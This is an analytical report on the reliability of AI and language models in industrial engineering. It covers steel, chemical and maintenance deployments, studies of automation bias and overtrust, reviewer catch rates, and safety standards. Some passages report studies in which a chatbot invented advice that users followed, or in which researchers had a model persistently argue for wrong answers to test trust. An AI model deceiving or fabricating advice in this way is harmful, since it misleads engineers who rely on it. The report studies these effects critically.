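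The language model then labels the machine Normal, Needs Attention or Not Enough Data and explains why. Its prompt lists the criteria, including overdue work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and odd meter readings. A separate program applies the same criteria as fixed rules, and the system compares the two labels. The developers use the disagreements to find reasoning errors and improve the prompt.

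That comparison covers only the label. O'Donncha and colleagues also write that the system revises or suppresses unsupported conclusions, but they give no rule that could test a sentence like "the repair history suggests a worn bearing". If fixed rules can produce the label, a company could display the rules' answer. The language model adds the explanation, which is harder to check.

To measure quality, the team had one model (GPT-OSS) write the summaries and another (Claude Sonnet 4) judge them.

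| What the writing model received | Unsupported statements | Label agrees with the rules | Findings per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work orders, general prompt | 0.7% | 68% | 4.9 |
| All evidence, general prompt | 0.3% | 70% | 4.9 |
| Work orders, prompt with the criteria | 0.2% | 89% | 3.2 |
| All evidence, prompt with the criteria | 0.2% or 0.8% | 89% or 91% | 3.3 |

(The last row has double entries because the paper's text and its table disagree.)

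As one would expect, the model followed the criteria much more often when it was told what they were. The low rates of unsupported statements are less impressive than they look. The judge rated each statement's factual support from 1 to 3, and only a 1 counted as unsupported. A statement that went partly beyond the data got a 2, so it was not counted. The judge also saw only the evidence that the software had prepared. If the software attached another machine's readings, a statement based on them would count as fully supported, and O'Donncha and colleagues say that links between sensors and machines are often partial or ambiguous.

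At face value, the rates are still good. With 3.3 findings per machine, a review of 1,500 machines would contain 10 to 40 unsupported findings.

The larger of the two deployments covered 1,500 machines of 16 types at 14 sites. The system classified a "substantial portion" of them as Not Enough Data, which suggests that it can withhold a diagnosis when it lacks data, though the paper gives no percentage. Staff sometimes overruled the system, mostly because of local knowledge or planned changes. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, though that count would have been the closest thing to a measure of accuracy in the field. It also doesn't compare the diagnoses with experts' diagnoses or with later breakdowns.

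The time saving is an estimate too. Practitioners told the team that collecting one machine's records from several programs takes 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 15 to 30 seconds for the system. For 1,500 machines, that is roughly 625 hours without the system and 12 with it. The 12 hours don't include checking the summaries. If an engineer spent ten minutes checking each one, the total would be about 260 hours, still less than half of 625.

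### Carbon in steel at Yongyang

Steelworks blow oxygen into molten iron in a converter to burn off carbon. The crew has to stop at the right moment, which they long judged by the colour of the flame and the sound of the vessel. Yongyang Special Steel in Hebei has used a model for this since February 2025. Yu (2026) reports in the local *Handan Daily* (*AI大模型打造“超级炼钢工”*) that the model was trained on 200,000 past heats (batches of steel) and uses readings from more than 10,000 sensors to adjust the blowing for each new heat.

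The headline figure is a rise in the carbon result from 75% to 97%, but Yu calls the 75% a "first-hit rate" and the 97% a "pass rate". A first-hit rate would normally be the share of heats with the right carbon content the first time the crew stops blowing, whereas a pass rate could also include heats that the crew corrected by blowing again. If the 97% includes corrected heats, some of the 22-point rise comes from the change of measure. The two terms may well mean the same thing, and Wallstreetcn's *工厂一线，大模型开始接老师傅的班了* gives both figures as pass rates, but neither account defines the terms.

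Neither gives the tolerance either, and it can affect the hit rate a lot. In Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *RH终点钢液碳质量分数的智能预测*, the same model predicts the carbon left in steel after a later vacuum treatment. Its hit rate is 91.26% if predictions may be off by up to 5 parts per million and 98.97% if they may be off by up to 7.

Chinese reports call the Yongyang system a *da moxing*, or "large model". They use the same term for language models, so it does not reliably indicate the type of software. Yicai's *内蒙古首个AI炼钢项目在包钢投用* describes a "large model" for steelmaking on the No. 1 converter at Baotou Steel. The company's engineers, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *基于神经网络与深度学习的转炉智慧炼钢系统开发与应用*, describe what is apparently the same system as a set of neural networks that analyse flame images, exhaust gas and sound, combined with physical equations for the process. They mention no language model.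 Yongyang's system also takes in sensor readings and outputs blowing settings, so its 97% figure belongs with the results for prediction models.

Other steelworks report similar successes and very different savings.

| Steelworks | Reported result | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Yongyang | Carbon pass rate of 97% | Over 20 yuan per tonne of steel |
| Baotou, No. 1 converter | Carbon and temperature both on target in over 90% of heats | 1–2 yuan per tonne of steel |
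| Shandong Steel, Rizhao | Higher yield in rolling, no accuracy figure | 3–6 yuan per tonne of steel |
| Nanjing Steel, blast furnaces | Over 90% accuracy for the furnace temperature trend, two hours ahead | 200 yuan per tonne of iron |

The Rizhao figures come from Chen and Zhang (2026), in *山东深耕垂域大模型赋能实体产业*, and the Nanjing ones from Zhou and Wang (2026), in *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩*. The smallest and largest savings differ by a factor of at least a hundred. Some of the difference is real, since blast furnaces and converters do different jobs and plants start from different levels, but the companies probably also count different things. Nanjing's ironmaking centre runs 165 models, and its 200 yuan saving can't be credited to any one of them.

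Nanjing's 90% is also hard to judge without a baseline. A blast furnace changes slowly, so a forecast that the present trend will continue might be right much of the time, and Zhou and Wang don't report how such a forecast would score. They do report that the share of first-grade iron rose from 80% to 99%, which is more persuasive because it measures the product.

Steelmakers outside China have built comparable software. A survey by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Research Progress on Development and Application of Digital Blast Furnace Ironmaking Technology*, lists POSCO in South Korea, Kardemir in Turkey and JFE Steel in Japan, which uses AI to analyse about 10,000 measuring points on a single furnace. These systems also work on furnace data, so they are no better as evidence of how reliable generated text is.

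### Fault warnings at Shandong Haihua

Shandong Haihua makes chlorine, and its chlorine compressors run around the clock in corrosive conditions with no spare. Experienced workers used to diagnose them by pressing a listening rod against the casing. Inspur, a Chinese technology group, helped the company build a system that predicts faults. The Wallstreetcn article reports that the system's accuracy was 60–70% when first deployed in late May 2025, 90% by August, and later above 95%. During that time, engineers repeatedly went back to the experienced workers to turn what the workers listened for into technical parameters.

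The initial accuracy of 60–70% may be the most useful number here, because Inspur already considered the system ready to install. Another plant that buys a similar system should probably expect accuracy like Haihua's at first, and several months of work with its own specialists.

The article doesn't define accuracy, so the 95% figure is hard to interpret. Because faults are rare, a system can score well on some definitions without detecting any. The company had four unplanned compressor stops in 2024, so a program that assessed the compressor once a day and always answered "no fault" would have been right on all but four days, or 98.9% of the time. An engineer would want to know how many of the real faults the system warned about and how many of its warnings were real.

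Unplanned stops fell from four in 2024 to none in 2025, and yearly maintenance costs fell from 800,000 yuan to 200,000. At more than 30,000 yuan an hour and at least eight hours a stop, four stops would cost at least 960,000 yuan. But the system wasn't running until the end of May, and there were no stops in the first five months of 2025 either. If stops happen at random at an average of four a year, the chance of none in the remaining seven months is about 10% even without the system. If 2024 was an unlucky year and the usual rate is two, the chance is about 31%.

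The saving on maintenance makes the result harder to interpret. Haihua used to do a minor overhaul every year and a major one every two years, replacing parts early to be safe. Doing less maintenance saves money immediately, but any extra wear might not show up for a few years. The company believes the prediction is good enough to make the old schedule wasteful. That may be true, but one year of results isn't enough to confirm it.

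The article says that Haihua's system combines large and small models, but it doesn't say which produce the fault predictions. Those predictions come from live monitoring of the equipment, so the small models trained on vibration and similar data probably produce most of them.

### What the language models do in these plants

Some companies explain more clearly how they divide work between small models, a language model and staff. Dazhong Daily's *工业大省有“模”力｜大模型里的“制造车间”* (2026) describes a glass-fibre factory that uses AInnoGC, a language model with 75 billion parameters. Small models predict the quality of the raw mix and monitor the furnace. AInnoGC interprets the engineer's question, calls the small models and other tools, and summarises the results. Staff approve the proposed remedy before the system creates a work order.

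Published figures tend to be for the first kind of model. Qian (2026) reports in *不只预警更懂生产！人工智能赋能传统能源产业提质增效* that at Shandong Energy, models that analyse video cut the time people spend reviewing footage of underground drilling by 90%. Prediction models raised the yield of clean coal by 0.2%, worth about 3 million yuan a year. The language model answers staff questions about regulations and procedures, but Qian gives no figure for how often its answers are right.

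The excavator maker Shandong Lingong shows the same pattern. *开局之年看中国·解码“产业大脑”丨当一台挖掘机学会“治未病”* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring current, voltage and power on the company's machines shortened repairs by 15% on average. Lingong also spent 6.47 million yuan on a large model whose repair assistant draws on past failures and standard work instructions. The assistant locates problems "in seconds", but the only percentage given for the model is an 80% cut in the personnel department's response time.

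One accuracy claim that does seem to concern generated text comes from Sinochem, a state-owned chemicals group. Its safety model uses rules, standards and accident cases to identify hazards and write plans for correcting them. In CCTV News's *我国化工领域全产业链安全垂类大模型发布* (2026), the project's leader says the model improved the accuracy of hazard checks by about 75%. If that is a relative rise in the share of correct checks, the old share was at most about 57%, since 1.75 times anything higher would exceed 100%. Such a low share would be alarming at a chemicals company. The leader may have meant something else, such as a 75% drop in errors, but the broadcaster doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

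ChemELLM 3.0 Pro is a language model for chemical engineering that the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics released in August 2026 with iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and others. Its developers have published test scores. It works as an agent with more than 400 tools and smaller agents. In *从“懂知识”到“会干活”*, Sun (2026) reports an example from the project's leader in which the model, asked to design a process, works out which physical properties it needs, calls simulation software, checks the results and drafts a proposal.

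Xinhua's *China's chemical engineering large language model upgraded with task execution ability* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy was 81.96% on text questions and 80.75% on questions that included other material, such as images. These question-answering tests don't measure the model's new ability to carry out tasks, where errors in successive steps can add up.

More than 300 companies, universities and institutes have registered to use ChemELLM, and software has called it over 14 million times. These figures are evidence of interest but not of accuracy, since the call count includes wrong answers. Photographs in Xinhuanet's *我国化工行业首个大模型发布新版本* (2026) show staff running trials on a pilot plant that uses the new version. For version 4.0, the institute plans to use mature processes, such as making olefins from methanol, as validation cases. That would be a much better test, because engineers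 already know how those plants behave.

How developers build such a model also affects what its test score means. A second article in the same newspaper series, *工业大省有“模”力｜浪潮海若词元工厂让行业大模型走出“对话框”、走进“产业端”* (2026), describes Inspur's work on a corrosion model for a petrochemical company. The client supplied about 50,000 records. Inspur added 100,000 from the industry and had a model generate over 400,000 more. People labelled 6,000 examples and three to five models labelled the rest, with people deciding only where the models disagreed. Another model wrote the final exam. Mistakes that several models share, like the common wrong answers in IndustrialKnowEval, could pass through every stage.

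### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The figures from Yongyang, Haihua and Nanjing all compare a plant with its own past. Such a comparison can show that something improved, and with enough data it can rule out chance. A converter with a 35-minute cycle makes about 1,200 heats in a month of continuous running. If the true hit rate is 75%, chance would move the monthly figure by about 2.5 points either way, so it can't explain a rise of 22 points.

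It is unclear how much of the 22-point jump the model caused. Yongyang also installed an AI system that grades scrap metal, which it says is 98% accurate. Steadier scrap should make the carbon easier to control, whether operators or the model control the blowing. The plant has also added new sensors and linked its ironmaking, steelmaking and rolling works. A different mix of products or a better supply of iron would also affect the figures. The size of the jump suggests that the model contributed, but 22 points is closer to an upper limit on its effect than to an estimate.

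Yongyang could easily test the model, because every heat ends with a carbon measurement. The crew could follow the model on a random half of the heats and work the old way on the rest. If the true rates were 97% with the model and 75% without it, two weeks on one converter would be plenty to see the difference. A company that didn't want to risk any steel could record the model's predictions without showing them to the crew, then compare them with the measurements and the crew's own judgement.

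For compressors this would take years, because they have so few faults. Haihua could pool its results with those of other plants that use the same system. It could also log every warning and inspect the part at the next overhaul. Without such a log, a successful warning and a false alarm look identical, because in both cases the part gets replaced and nothing breaks. Yongyang's maintenance system issued 23 warnings in six months, and Yu doesn't report how many were correct.

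Published results also suffer from selection bias, because plants that abandon a system rarely publish figures about it. The review *转炉终点预测模型技术发展与展望* notes that most converter control models came from abroad, suited Chinese conditions poorly, and were often abandoned for manual control. If ten plants install a model and only the three that keep it publish results, those results can all be accurate and still mislead a buyer about the odds of success.

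### Why missing incident reports prove little

None of these accounts describes generated text causing a mistake in an engineering document or decision. They are announcements, news features and a developers' paper, and their writers had little reason to look for such mistakes.

Accident investigators and professional reporting schemes would be better placed, but even they may not see the language model's part. Suppose an engineer gets a wrong pressure limit from an assistant, copies it into a procedure and signs it, and a seal fails a year later. Investigators will find the wrong number and the signature, and will probably record a human error. The source of the number may be forgotten unless the company kept the conversation.

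Mistakes that a reviewer catches are usually corrected in the draft and not reported. Some schemes, such as NASA's confidential one for American aviation, collect errors that did no harm, but they depend on people noticing an error and choosing to report it. Omissions, such as a failure mode missing from an FMEA, are even harder to trace.

If a system gives 10,000 answers with no reported serious errors, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3 in 10,000. This assumes that people would have noticed and reported every serious error. If they notice and report only one in twenty, the same record is compatible with a rate of up to about 60 in 10,000.

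Incidents have also had little time to come to light. *中 산업용 AI 시장 2030년 3000억위안 돌파 전망* (Kim, 2026) cites a study by the Chinese research firm 36Kr in which the share of industrial companies using language models or AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. A design error can take years to cause a failure, so most documents these companies have drafted with a language model are too new for their mistakes to have shown.

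## How engineers use a model's answers

Most industrial knowledge models leave the final decision to a person. Lee and Su's framework depends on experts to validate its output. According to Tetteh and colleagues, developers of hazard-analysis tools commonly assume that "the model supplies breadth and recall, the engineer supplies judgement". The protection this gives depends on how many of the model's mistakes the engineer notices.

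### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 50 errors lets 10 through. The company then buys a better model that makes half as many errors. Because the reviewer now rarely finds anything wrong, they check less carefully and catch only 50% of the 25 errors. On average, 12.5 errors get through, slightly more than with the less accurate model.

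These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

errors passed = answers × error rate × (1 − share caught).

With the better model, the reviewer has to catch at least 60% of the errors for the company to be no worse off than before. If the reviewer still caught 80%, only 5 errors would get through. If the model's error rate fell below 1%, fewer than 10 would get through even without review. Overtrust therefore does the most harm when a model is accurate enough for engineers to trust it but still makes too many errors to be used without review.

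Hospital records show that radiologists accepted more of a machine's findings over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as they read more than 100,000 scans with software that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first and 12% by the second year.

A fall in the rejection rate could mean that radiologists have learned when the software is right, that the software has improved, or that radiologists are looking less carefully. Radiologists can also be wrong to overrule the software. When they diagnosed a clot that it hadn't found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of those clots may have dissolved under treatment, but some of the diagnoses were probably mistakes.

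### Industrial and technical users

Few experiments have measured how often engineers follow wrong advice in their own line of work. The closest industrial experiment is reported in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), in which 134 industrial decision-makers solved three problems in a manufacturing scenario using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and tables.

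| Problem | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.933 | 0.857 |
| Middle | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Hardest | 0.470 | 0.502 |

Only the gap on the easiest problem is too large to put down to chance. The chatbot users also found the work less demanding, but this difference shrank as the problems got harder. People who rated their own data skills as low seemed to benefit most from the chatbot. Everyone solved the problems in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the drop on the last one.

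Figliè and colleagues asked participants whether they would act on the system's information without checking it elsewhere, and the chatbot users were no more willing to do so than the dashboard users. The researchers didn't plant any errors in the chatbot's answers, so their results can't show how many a manager would catch.

People don't always act on their doubts. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants used a chatbot to help with computer security settings, and they completed 16 of 30 tasks by following incorrect advice. Four of them had rated their trust in the chatbot as very low. One said they followed the instructions because they didn't know how to set up a firewall. An engineer who asks a model about an unfamiliar compressor is in a similar position.

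The researchers also had a chatbot that was meant to give good advice, but it sometimes invented things. Participants didn't question the invented advice, so the researchers discovered it only when they read the logs afterwards. Participants did lose trust when the chatbot sent them to a menu that didn't exist. They noticed only the errors that stopped them working. Similarly, an engineer would notice a database query that fails but could miss one that runs and returns the wrong count.

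*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes a more controlled test. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. They then measured how often the model could still persuade participants in the fifth conversation, where they also told it which answer to argue for.

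| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants never learned the correct answer | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

People couldn't tell the two apart until they got feedback, and the difference between 38% and 48% without it wasn't statistically significant. They started out trusting the model and became more sceptical only when they had evidence against it. In another experiment, people trusted the model more than a human adviser (83% against 65%).

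The participants weren't engineers, and at least the first group were psychology students. The two-option questions were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% right. An engineer would know more about a chiller than these students knew about their questions. But feedback probably affects engineers in a similar way, and they get it on some judgments more than others. A technician who opens a compressor soon finds out whether the bearings were worn, but an engineer who accepts a "controllability 2" rating may never learn that it should have been a 3.

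### What people say they would do

Surveys of working habits are more reassuring than the experiments. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed rejected the idea of deploying generated code without review. This is evidence about their standards, which may differ from what they do in practice.

People can rely on automation much more than they say they would. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they wouldn't. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites a study of ship's officers in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in automation, yet many went on trusting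 compromised systems in their first simulations. Part of the reason was that instructors had set up the simulators, and trainees rarely question an instructor's setup.

Chip designers give a better reason for not worrying much about accuracy, which is that their work already goes through tests and reviews that catch most mistakes, whoever made them. None of those interviewed for *Controlling Context* (2025) saw a model's errors as a reason to avoid it. With such tests, engineers don't have to spot errors by reading, but no comparable test can show that a hazard is missing from an FMEA.

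Little manufacturing research examines how well people check a model's answers. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, reviewed 76 papers that applied language models or similar AI in manufacturing. Many mention a "human in the loop", but the reviewers found that operators typically just write prompts or passively supervise. Few papers explain how an operator's judgement should change the system's output, and no systematic method exists for building verification into these systems.

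Only eight of the papers were about repair and maintenance, and the reviewers found few validated field studies among them. They excluded conference papers, where much AI research appears, so they will have missed some work. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues propose their own structure, which includes a verification module, and say nobody has validated it.

### Doctors, pathologists and consultants

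Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Stein distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an engineer drops a hazard because the model didn't list it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an engineer replaces a healthy bearing because the model advised it.

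The best measurements of how people use a model's answers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
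|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong, so the 50% catch rate in the calculation above isn't especially pessimistic. However, the experiment was artificial because the researchers made up the suggestions and deliberately made nearly a third of the later ones wrong.

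In another experiment that Stein describes, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. By those figures, advice that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time would still raise accuracy on average. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was 9.1 points below the level without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the 11.3-point drop. The clinicians evidently couldn't use the explanations to spot the bias.

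The best-known result from office work comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited in *The Competence Shadow*. They gave 758 management consultants tasks to do with and without AI. The AI improved their work on tasks the model could do well, but on tasks it could not do well, they did 19 percentage points worse with its help than without it. That model is now several generations old, and a current one would probably handle more of the tasks it failed at. But engineers also struggle to know which questions are beyond the model, and they can't tell from how fluent an answer is.

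### Experts who resist wrong advice

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed thirteen studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of work.

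On this evidence, an experienced chiller engineer should do better than a psychology student. Dratsch's radiologists are a reason for doubt, though, because they were also specialists reading the kind of image they read at work.

Two recent studies found that trained people fairly rarely abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first on their own and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these wrong changes more common, but it made the errors larger.

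*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with US Army cadets at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

The 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the advice was right, and the 9% and 3.9% appear to be too. The review calculation should use the share of wrong advice that people accept, which is higher. For example, if the AI had been wrong in a fifth of the pathologists' cases, 7% of all cases would be 35% of the wrong ones. The pathologists also gave their own answers before they saw the advice, which may have helped them stick to those answers.

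Rejecting correct advice can also do harm. An engineer who dismisses a true warning about falling oil pressure may lose the compressor. If a company tells its staff to distrust the model, they will follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. If an engineer can accept a draft FMEA entry with one click but has to fill in five fields to change it, more wrong entries will probably go uncorrected.

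### The competence shadow

In *The Competence Shadow*, independent researcher Umair Siddique argues that reviewing a model's draft makes it harder for engineers to think of hazards the model left out, because the draft narrows the range of hazards they consider. He describes four mechanisms and gives each a factor for how much of an engineer's ability to find further hazards remains.

| Mechanism | What happens | Factor |
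|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft suggests what kinds of failure to think about, and other kinds come to mind less easily | 0.8 |
| Attention | The engineer spends most of the time checking the listed hazards and little looking for others | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer finds a hazard that isn't in the draft, doubts it, and sometimes drops it | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule | 0.6 |

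Suppose the model finds a share *m* of all the real hazards, and the engineer working alone would find a share *h*. If the model drafts first and one engineer reviews, the expected share found is

Q = m + (1 − m) × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × h.

The first term is what the model found. The second is the engineer's contribution, which can come only from the hazards the model missed. Siddique sets *m* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85. The four factors multiply to about 0.10, so the engineer finds only 0.10 × 0.85, or roughly 8.6%, of the hazards the model missed. The total is

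Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68.

The engineer alone would have found 85%, so the model's help makes the analysis 17 percentage points worse.

Siddique calls these values illustrative, says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and asks for controlled studies. His conclusion holds for many values, as he says, but not if all four effects are mild. If all four factors were 1, the engineer and the model together would find 95% of the hazards. The model-first arrangement would find as many hazards as the engineer alone if the four factors multiplied to about 0.67, for example if each were slightly above 0.9.

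The attention factor causes the largest loss, 17 of the 27 points between 95% and 68%. It is also the most doubtful factor. The 0.3 is a guess at the share of time the engineer spends looking for new hazards, and the formula assumes that 30% of the time turns up 30% of the hazards. Engineers probably think of the obvious ones quickly, so the real loss may well be smaller.

The paper also has an arithmetic error. Siddique writes that the model would have to find at least 74% of the hazards for the model-first arrangement to match the engineer alone, but his formula gives 84%.

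He compares four ways of dividing the work:

| Who does what | Hazards found, by Siddique's estimate |
|---|---|
| The model drafts and an engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the model handles formatting and cross-references to standards | 84% |
| An engineer drafts and the model then looks for gaps | 90% |

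These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the 88% is for three engineers and the 68% is for one. With three reviewers, the model-first figure would be about 73%. In the formula for separate work, the model adds almost nothing, since three engineers would find 87.8% without it and 87.9% with it.

The 90% figure for the engineer who drafts first holds only if managers don't shorten the schedule. Siddique says time pressure applies to this arrangement too but leaves it out of the formula. If time were cut by 40%, as in the model-first case, the engineer would find 51% of the hazards while drafting, and the model would bring the total to about 67%. Under these assumptions, drafting first helps only if the engineer gets enough time to do it.

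Letting the engineer think first has some support from outside the theory. Siddique cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on AI when the task's design made them think for themselves.

### Measuring the reviewers

A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Stein, who writes about safety reviews at nuclear regulators, recommends occasionally inserting deliberate errors into the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers find. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including hazards removed from a list, and someone has to remove them before the document is passed on.

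Repeating the test every few months would show whether reviewers become careless as they get used to a good model. Stein warns that a review aid that is 95% accurate may do the most harm after people have learned that checking is usually a waste of time. Its reviewers see 19 right answers for every wrong one, so they can easily learn this. Nuclear reviews take months, which gives reviewers time to think but also to form habits.

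Stein also recommends that a qualified person form a view on safety-significant findings before seeing the model's, that staff do some reviews without AI to keep the skill, and that one named person be responsible for each judgement. Adding more reviewers may not help much. In the research he cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, and each member may assume that somebody else has checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, but following a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

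A careful reviewer can also miss problems in the software around the model. Tetteh and colleagues applied their hazard-analysis method to their own kind of tool, treating the engineer, the model and the checking software as parts of one system. They found hazards such as unlogged calls to the model, reports emailed with validation errors still open, and tampered system descriptions that steer the whole analysis. An engineer who reads only the finished report wouldn't see any of these.

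### Standards and professional responsibility

Functional-safety standards already have rules for software tools. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and how likely they are to notice. If they are highly confident of noticing, they don't have to produce further evidence that the tool is fit for use. A team that assumes expert review will catch errors can therefore need less evidence about its language model. Siddique objects that these rules, and similar ones in the general standard IEC 61508, cover incorrect output but not how a tool changes its user's thinking.

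Standards bodies are still developing rules for AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of AI to design safety functions, but as a technical report it describes methods and sets no requirements. Its successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions.

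Part 1 was a committee draft when Siddique cited it in 2026. Part 3, which gives examples, was also a committee draft, and ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can still change, and nobody has to follow them. Annex C of the Part 1 draft covers AI-based software tools. Siddique objects that it assumes a single way of working, in which the AI produces something and a person reviews it. He suggests that independent assessors ask whether the person or the AI wrote the first draft, because two identical FMEA tables can come from very different amounts of thought.

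Engineering licensing bodies mostly apply their existing rules, under which the engineer who signs a document is responsible for it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors lets licensees use AI like any other software but says they shouldn't rely on it without reviewing its output. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers that their ethical and professional obligations still apply. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use". Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves the final decision with the engineer and holds AI-assisted work to the same safety standards as any other work.

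In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a position statement on AI from NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards. The board noted that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require a licensee who uses AI to keep direct control of the work, oversee all the data that go into it, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. An engineer who uses AI to count chiller alarms must therefore be able to write the query, and one who uses it for a hazard analysis must be able to do the analysis. An engineer who has spent several years only reviewing drafts may no longer be able to do a hazard analysis.
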